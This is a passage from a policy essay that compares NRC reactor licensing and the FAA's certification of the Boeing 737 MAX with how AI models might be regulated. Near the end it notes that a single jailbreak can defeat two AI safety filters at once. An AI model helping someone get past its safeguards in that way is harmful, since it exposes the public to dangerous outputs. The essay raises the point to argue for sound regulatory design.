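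Oklo was free to apply again, and later that year it sent the NRC a plan for a new application. It has since enlarged the design from 1.5 megawatts to 75. In 2025 it turned to the Energy Department, which can authorise some reactors under its own programme.

### A test with six parts

Outsiders must ask for a hearing, usually within 60 days of a public notice, and cannot send requests to the company. They must show that they have a personal stake. For most major reactor licences, living within 50 miles of the site is enough, according to the NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards*. They must also submit at least one "contention", a specific claim about what is wrong with the application. A licensing board, normally a lawyer and two technical experts, decides whether to admit the contention.

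The test is in section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's regulations, published in the eCFR. A case from New Jersey shows how it works. In 2005 a company called AmerGen applied to run the Oyster Creek reactor for another 20 years. Water had corroded part of the steel shell around the reactor, and a coalition of citizens' groups objected that AmerGen had no plan to keep measuring the steel there. A contention like theirs has to do six things:

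1. State the issue specifically. "The plant is old and unsafe" would fail, but "the application includes no regular ultrasonic measurements of this part of the shell" is specific enough.
2. Briefly explain the basis for the claim, in this case the earlier corrosion.
3. Fall within the scope of the proceeding. Renewal cases mostly concern ageing equipment, so corrosion is in scope but evacuation plans are not.
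4. Matter to a finding that the NRC has to make. The NRC must find that the operator will manage the effects of ageing, and nobody can manage corrosion without knowing how thick the steel is.
5. Give the supporting facts or expert opinions, with their sources.
6. Show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by citing the passages in dispute or by identifying what the application leaves out.

The board admitted the contention in 2006. The groups had found the gap by reading the application, so they did not need AmerGen's own data. AmerGen then promised regular measurements, which resolved that contention, and the groups filed a new one arguing that the measurements would be too infrequent. The board admitted that too, but rejected several others about the shell. NRC staff were also asking about the same steel, so the groups were not the only source of pressure behind AmerGen's promise.

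New Jersey did worse in the same case. It argued that the environmental review should consider an aircraft attack on the plant, a plausible danger only four years after the September 11 attacks. But the NRC held that these reviews did not have to cover terrorism, so the board rejected the contention as out of scope and immaterial. A federal appeals court upheld the rejection in 2009. The board will not hear a contention about a danger that the law does not require the NRC to consider, however well the challenger documents it.

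### Who has to persuade the board

Once a board admits a contention, the applicant has the burden of proof unless the board orders otherwise. At Oyster Creek, the groups first had to show that there was a real dispute, and AmerGen then had to show that its plan was good enough.

The thinnest section of the shell averaged about 0.064 inches thicker than the required minimum. AmerGen planned to measure it every four years, so the steel would have to corrode 0.016 inches a year to use up the margin between measurements. AmerGen said corrosion had practically stopped after workers removed wet sand and coated the steel in 1992. The groups disputed how much margin was left and how reliable the coating was.

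The board ruled for AmerGen in 2007, and the NRC renewed the licence in 2009. If the board had found the two sides' experts equally convincing, AmerGen should have lost.

The EU's scientific panel must also give reasons when it warns about an AI model, but the Commission can ignore the warning. A licensing board must resolve a contention it has admitted, unless the parties settle it or the applicant fixes the problem.

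### Why the test became stricter

Before 1989, challengers only had to state the basis for their contentions with "reasonable specificity". Hearings grew longer after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979. According to the NRC history, reactors entering the licensing process in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to begin commercial operation. By 1981, analysts expected reactors whose owners had applied in 1970 to take more than 12 years. Hearings were only one cause of the delays, but the commissioners feared that finished plants would stand idle until the hearings ended, which could cost billions of dollars.

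The commissioners approved the stricter test by five votes to none. Chilk's *Staff Requirements* (1989) records the decision and summarises the arguments on both sides. Electric utilities said that the old rule admitted hypothetical and meritless claims, and that challengers used discovery, the right to demand documents from the other side, to search for objections. States, local governments and citizens' groups replied that they would now need evidence before they could get the documents that contained it. They argued that this moved the burden of proof from the applicant to them.

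EPA had the same problem with chemicals already on the market, because it needed evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would produce that evidence. The NRC answered that challengers did not have to prove their case at this stage, and that a single fact or expert opinion could be enough.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, challenged the rule in court because it required challengers to file their contentions before NRC staff had finished their own safety and environmental studies. If a study later revealed a problem, the NRC could still refuse a late contention, for example because it would delay the case. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Silberman, 1990). The law provides for a "hearing" but does not prescribe how to run one. The court held that the NRC may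 not bar all parties from raising an issue that the agency agrees is material, but may exclude late evidence about an issue that challengers could have spotted in the application.

The rule on late contentions has since become more lenient. Challengers now have good cause to file late if they act promptly on new and materially different information, though they must still pass the six-part test.

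Deadlines can still end a case early. When a whistleblowers' group opposed renewing the licenses of the Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland, the NRC refused to give it more time except in "unavoidable and extreme circumstances". The group won in the D.C. Circuit in 1999, but the court then withdrew its judgment, heard the case again and ruled for the NRC (*Nat'l Whistleblower Center v. Nuclear Reg. Comm'n*).

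Failing the test now has more serious consequences for challengers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that only people the NRC has admitted as parties can challenge a licence in court, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* (2025). Anyone else can only appeal their own exclusion.

The two sides still disagree about the test. *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (Orrick, 2026) says that the procedures have remained slow and costly, and have sometimes led to long disputes over issues that matter little for safety. Oyster Creek suggests that outsiders can pass the test if they have expert help and the flaw is visible in a public document. People who had a valid concern but no data, and so never filed anything, are much harder to count.

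### What a review costs

NuScale, an American company, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small reactor design. The application ran to more than 12,000 pages, and the company made about two million pages of supporting material available to NRC auditors. NuScale says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour on the application. Much of that work was engineering a careful designer would have done anyway.

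NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of NuScale's reactor design in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023, just over six years after the company applied. By then, NuScale wanted to sell a 77-megawatt version of the 50-megawatt reactor. That version needed separate approval, which the NRC granted in May 2025 after a review of less than two years. NuScale's first planned American plant had already been cancelled because of rising costs.

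The NRC bills applicants by the hour. Its standard rate for fiscal year 2025 was $318. Since October 2025, applicants for advanced reactors have paid a reduced rate of $148 under the 2024 ADVANCE Act. NuScale reported that the first phase of its review took more than 115,000 staff hours, which would have cost about $30 million at the rates of the time if the NRC billed for every hour. Outsiders who challenge a licence pay for their own lawyers and experts.

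A question that takes NRC staff 100 hours to write, discuss and close costs the applicant $31,800 at the standard rate or $14,800 at the reduced rate, on top of the applicant's own work. Because the NRC bills by the hour, the applicant's fees cover the staff time spent on an extra question, whereas FDA charges drug companies a flat fee and collects nothing more for asking one. NRC engineers earn no bonus for asking questions, and Congress limits the agency's total budget, but nobody at the agency has much financial reason to consider whether an answer is worth $31,800. Hourly billing does give applicants a reason to file a complete application, since every gap leads to questions they must pay for.

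### The 2025 order

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and one year for decisions on keeping existing ones running. The order also called for caps on hourly fees to enforce the deadlines. If a review ran late, the NRC would eventually have to continue it without charging the applicant. A reactor is not automatically licensed if the NRC misses the deadline. In its 2026 proposal for faster hearings, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, the NRC interprets the order as requiring approval only if the application meets the agency's requirements.

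The final version of that rule applies to hearings the NRC announces on or after 3 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), challengers must now name the legal requirement behind each contention and say whether the application omits something or deals with it inadequately. The NRC expects most cases to take between 11 and 13.5 months and the simplest to take less than six. It dropped a plan to stop non-lawyers from representing groups.

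Hearings used to wait for the staff's technical review, but will now start as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). This saves time, but challengers may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. The Union of Concerned Scientists made a similar complaint in 1990.

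The NRC has also changed the checks that do not depend on outside challengers. The law requires a hearing on every new reactor, even if nobody objects. The NRC used to hold this hearing near the end of the review, but announced in June that it would hold it at an early stage instead. The public will learn about the project sooner, but an early hearing cannot test conclusions that the staff have not yet reached. Another rule would limit an independent committee of safety experts to the reviews that the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" issues. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

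Since October, applicants have been able to reuse test data from reactors built under Energy Department and Pentagon programmes. This could help companies such as Oklo that start with the Energy Department. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, critics object that some of the data may be classified and that those programmes tolerate different levels of risk. The NRC says it will still review each application independently.

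The Nuclear Regulatory Commission will have fewer people to review applications. The White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 200 full-time staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most experienced people were leaving and would "be replaced by interns and fellows". An engineer with a fixed deadline and less help can ask fewer questions, accept weaker answers or recommend a refusal. The order's supporters presumably hope that engineers will ask fewer questions and leave out only the unimportant ones.

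### Could an AI regulator use these rules?

Lawmakers could easily give AI regulators the same power to refuse an application because the developer has not answered their questions. An official worried about nerve agents could ask how the developer had tested for that danger and refuse approval until the developer answered adequately. Officials should have to explain why each question matters, to prevent the endless requests that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill might allow.

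The six-part test would also suit AI in some respects. Suppose a developer must publish a safety case, and a chemist notices that it reports no trials with the model's safeguards removed. The chemist could cite the section, explain why the omission matters and attach a study of an earlier model. An official could check this objection in an afternoon. If the developer had redacted that section, though, the chemist might never notice the omission.

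The third and fourth parts would be harder to apply, because they assume that the law tells the regulator what it must find before it approves anything. California's law does not require any official to find that a model is safe, so a legislature would have to write a standard for that finding before a contention could be material to it.

Nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods for calculating risk, and they know a lot about how often equipment fails. If records show that a backup pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, two such pumps should both fail about once in a million, provided no single cause disables both. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, this kind of calculation is central to classifying equipment and planning for emergencies under a licensing option that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in March.

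The same calculation would be misleading for AI safeguards. If two filters each block 99% of dangerous requests, multiplying their failure rates suggests that only one request in 10,000 will get past both. But one jailbreak may defeat both filters, and an attacker who finds it will use it every time. Ordinary pump failures don't involve an attacker searching for weaknesses. Pumps also have decades of failure records, which a model that finished training last month does not.

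The timetable would also have to change for AI. Until this month, the rules gave challengers 60 days to file, the applicant 25 days to answer, the challengers seven days to reply and the board 45 days to rule. Deciding whether to hear a dispute could therefore take 137 days. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in under eight months, so an AI regulator would probably have to invite objections while the model was still in training.

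## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Nuclear regulators use their own engineers to question applicants, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, often relies on the manufacturer's engineers to check a design on its behalf. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then learned that FAA officials had relied on an outdated description of the plane's software when deciding how much training pilots needed.

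### Inspectors on the company's payroll

No American airline may fly a new type of airliner until the FAA approves it, so the plane stays grounded if the agency does not act. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. But the law lets the agency delegate that finding to the manufacturer's employees.

About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. Boeing paid and supervised these employees. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people, or about one for every 33 of them.

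The FAA relies on delegates because it has too few engineers and because the people who designed a system usually understand it best. Regulators in other countries delegate too. Delegation also saves the government money, because the manufacturer pays the delegates' salaries and the FAA generally charges American manufacturers no fee for certification.

For a long time, letting manufacturers approve their own certification work appeared to work very well. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and only one passenger had died in a US airline accident since 2010.

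In principle, the FAA delegates routine work and reviews anything new or critical to safety itself. It had delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the plane. The delegates had also become less independent. The FAA used to appoint them individually, and each dealt with a contact at the agency. Under a system the FAA created in 2005, Boeing chose its own delegates, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's experts. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

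### A description that went out of date

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous model, the 737 NG, and tended to push the nose up in one kind of sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Airline pilots would almost never fly such a turn, so MCAS seemed unlikely to matter to them.

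Boeing then found that it also needed MCAS at low speeds. The original version worked between about Mach 0.6 and 0.8. The new version worked from Mach 0.2, which covers take-off and landing, and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

Separate FAA offices decided whether the plane was airworthy and how much training its pilots needed. Boeing told the airworthiness officials about the change but not the training officials, according to the statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true in its 2021 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Justice Department.

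| Date | What happened to MCAS | What the training officials heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | It works only in sharp, high-speed turns | Boeing tells them so, correctly |
| March 2016 | Boeing managers approve the wider version | Boeing asks to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agree |
| August 2016 | The wider version is part of the design | Still unaware of it, they provisionally accept training on a computer |
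| November 2016 | Boeing's chief technical pilot notices it working at low speed in a simulator | Boeing proposes deleting MCAS from their draft training report |
| January 2017 | No further change | Boeing reminds them to delete it |
| July 2017 | The plane is in service | They publish the report without MCAS |

After the simulator session, the chief technical pilot wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing later admitted that the two men then knowingly kept the change from the training officials.

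A great deal of Boeing's money depended on whether the FAA required simulator training for 737 MAX pilots. Computer-based training took a pilot a few hours on a tablet, whereas simulator training required expensive machines and took pilots away from paying flights. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulators. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so that promise alone could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

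Information about the redesign also failed to spread within the FAA. Test pilots in one office knew about it because it affected their flights, but they did not tell the other offices. The office that supervised Boeing's delegates did not know because Boeing had not updated the certification plans that office held. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments. The panel thought that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls.

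Boeing told the committee that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly described it to the FAA by name as a new system. That is true but incomplete. In 2013, Boeing employees also agreed to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". An FAA delegate at Boeing approved the plan.

### The ten-second test

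Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated in error, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. FAA guidance allowed them four seconds to respond. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

Boeing recorded this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the FAA's delegates knew about it. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no rule required them to. The delegates were supposed to observe and report on the agency's behalf, but they treated checking compliance as their whole job.

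MCAS also depended on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A delegate asked in 2015 whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS fought the pilot, a delegate raised the problem again, but Boeing colleagues dismissed it. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. The chief project engineer, who approved the new version, later told the committee he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had needed ten seconds.

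On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and killed all 157. Three days later the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, after China, the EU and Canada had already done so.

Simulator training might not have prevented the crashes, since it would have had to include this MCAS failure. Some evidence suggests that knowing the right response was enough. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS misfired on the same aircraft, and the crew landed safely after an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit told them which switches to use.

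### A fine equal to the saving

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the FAA's training decision. It agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms of a $2.5 billion settlement:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines for the grounding | $1,770 million |
| Compensation to the families of the dead | $500 million |
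| Criminal fine | $243.6 million |

The fine made up less than a tenth of the total, and money Boeing had already paid the airlines counted towards the airlines' share. Prosecutors set the fine at the lowest figure the sentencing guidelines allowed, which was Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. If the chance of detection were one in ten, as the opening example assumed, the fine would have had to exceed $2.4 billion to deter concealment.

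The grounding cost Boeing far more than that. But the threat of such losses does little to deter people who don't expect a crash. The two pilots may well have thought MCAS was harmless and considered the training officials' questions a nuisance. An AI developer could likewise hide a test result because it would delay a release, without believing the model is dangerous.

The only person tried was Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding Boeing's airline customers. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Boeing's admissions did not bind him, and the jury had to judge what he himself had known and intended.

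In January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms. In 2025 prosecutors offered a deal without a conviction, under which Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including $445 million for the families. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) said a conviction could have put Boeing's federal contracts at risk.

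Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he could not reject it because prosecutors had not acted in bad faith (Claims Journal, 2025). A government that depends on a company's products may hesitate to impose its heaviest penalty on that company, and several AI developers also sell to the US government.

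### Proving that somebody knew

The general federal law against lying to the government applies to almost any dealing with an agency, even when nobody is under oath. Prosecutors must prove that a statement was false, that it mattered to the agency's decision, and that the speaker made it "knowingly and willfully". Honest or careless mistakes are therefore not crimes under this law.

In the MAX case, the description Boeing gave in June 2015 was true. The redesign made it false, but by Boeing's account the man responsible for briefing the training officials did not find out until November 2016. When the officials made their provisional decision in August 2016, others at Boeing had the right information but he apparently did not. A law against knowingly lying could not have prevented that decision.

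Silence is even harder to punish. The law also covers hiding an important fact, but courts have generally required a legal duty to reveal it. In 2008 a federal appeals court threw out a former official's concealment convictions because he had no such duty when he asked ethics officers for advice. Nobody at Boeing had a duty to volunteer the ten-second test, so not mentioning it was probably lawful. The conspiracy charge avoided some of these difficulties because it covers an agreement to obstruct an agency by dishonest means. Prosecutors still had to show intent.

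By contrast, the EU can fine an AI developer for a misleading answer that was merely negligent.

### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, created the missing duty to disclose. A company seeking to certify a large airliner must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. The company must also disclose any condition it expects to have catastrophic results, and report any later change or discovery that would materially alter what it has submitted.

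The first rule would have covered the existence of MCAS, the second arguably the ten-second test, and the third the redesign. The act also requires the FAA to put its specialists on one team for each such project, which should make it less likely that one office has information another lacks.

A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA has a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor, but it must still prove that the company acted knowingly. The penalty is also small enough that, even at the maximum, Boeing would have needed to commit 244 violations before the penalties exceeded what it saved on training.

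The changes to delegation may matter more. Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each newly chosen delegate at an aircraft designer. Managers at makers of large airliners may not interfere with delegates' work. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating findings about a critical system. If that last rule had applied when the MAX was certified, the FAA should have checked the basis for Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

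Boeing still pays the delegates. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the same act reported that Boeing had reorganised the delegates' management and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But it found that managers could still punish a delegate through pay or the ranking used for layoffs. In October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and fixing Boeing's production problems were not effective. That audit concerned factories more than designs, so it is only indirect evidence about the new disclosure rules.

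In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of violations. According to the agency, a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the delegate had found that the plane did not meet the standards. The delegate evidently resisted at first, and the FAA found out about the pressure, which is better than what happened in 2016. Later that month, the agency let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for individual planes, a power it had taken away for the 737 MAX in 2019.

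### When an AI developer runs the tests

AI developers already do most of the testing that governments rely on, usually without formal delegation. Their safety teams are in much the same position as Boeing's delegates. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to hire an outside verifier to sign the report, but the developers would still pay for it.

A model's description can also become outdated faster than an aircraft's. Suppose a developer tests a model in March, finds that it gives amateurs no useful help with a nerve agent, and tells the regulator so. In April the developer trains the model further on chemistry papers. The employee who deals with the regulator may not hear about this, and in May an official approves the model based on the March result, without anyone having lied.

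A regulator could guard against this by requiring every result to include the exact version tested, and by requiring the developer to report any later training that might change the result. It could also require an executive to confirm, just before release, that someone had asked the engineers what had changed. This would make it harder for the executive to plead ignorance, and asking the engineers might reveal the problem in time.

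In AI review, the equivalent of the ten-second test is an alarming result that the official reporting form doesn't cover. California protects safety staff who report such a result but doesn't require them to. A law could require anyone who tests a model on a regulator's behalf to report such results directly to the regulator, even if no rule was broken. Some reports would be false alarms, and the regulator would need enough staff to read them all.

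It would also help if the report reached the right official. The FAA's offices had split the review of the 737 MAX among themselves, much as the export-control bureau and CAISI split the review of Claude Fable 5.

Aviation has a safeguard that AI lacks. Airliners carry flight recorders, which independent investigators recover after a crash, so Boeing's account of MCAS was discredited soon after the first accident. If someone used a model to help make a weapon, the record of the conversation might be on the developer's servers, or on a private computer if the developer had published the weights. Investigators might never learn that a model was involved, let alone that its developer had described it wrongly.
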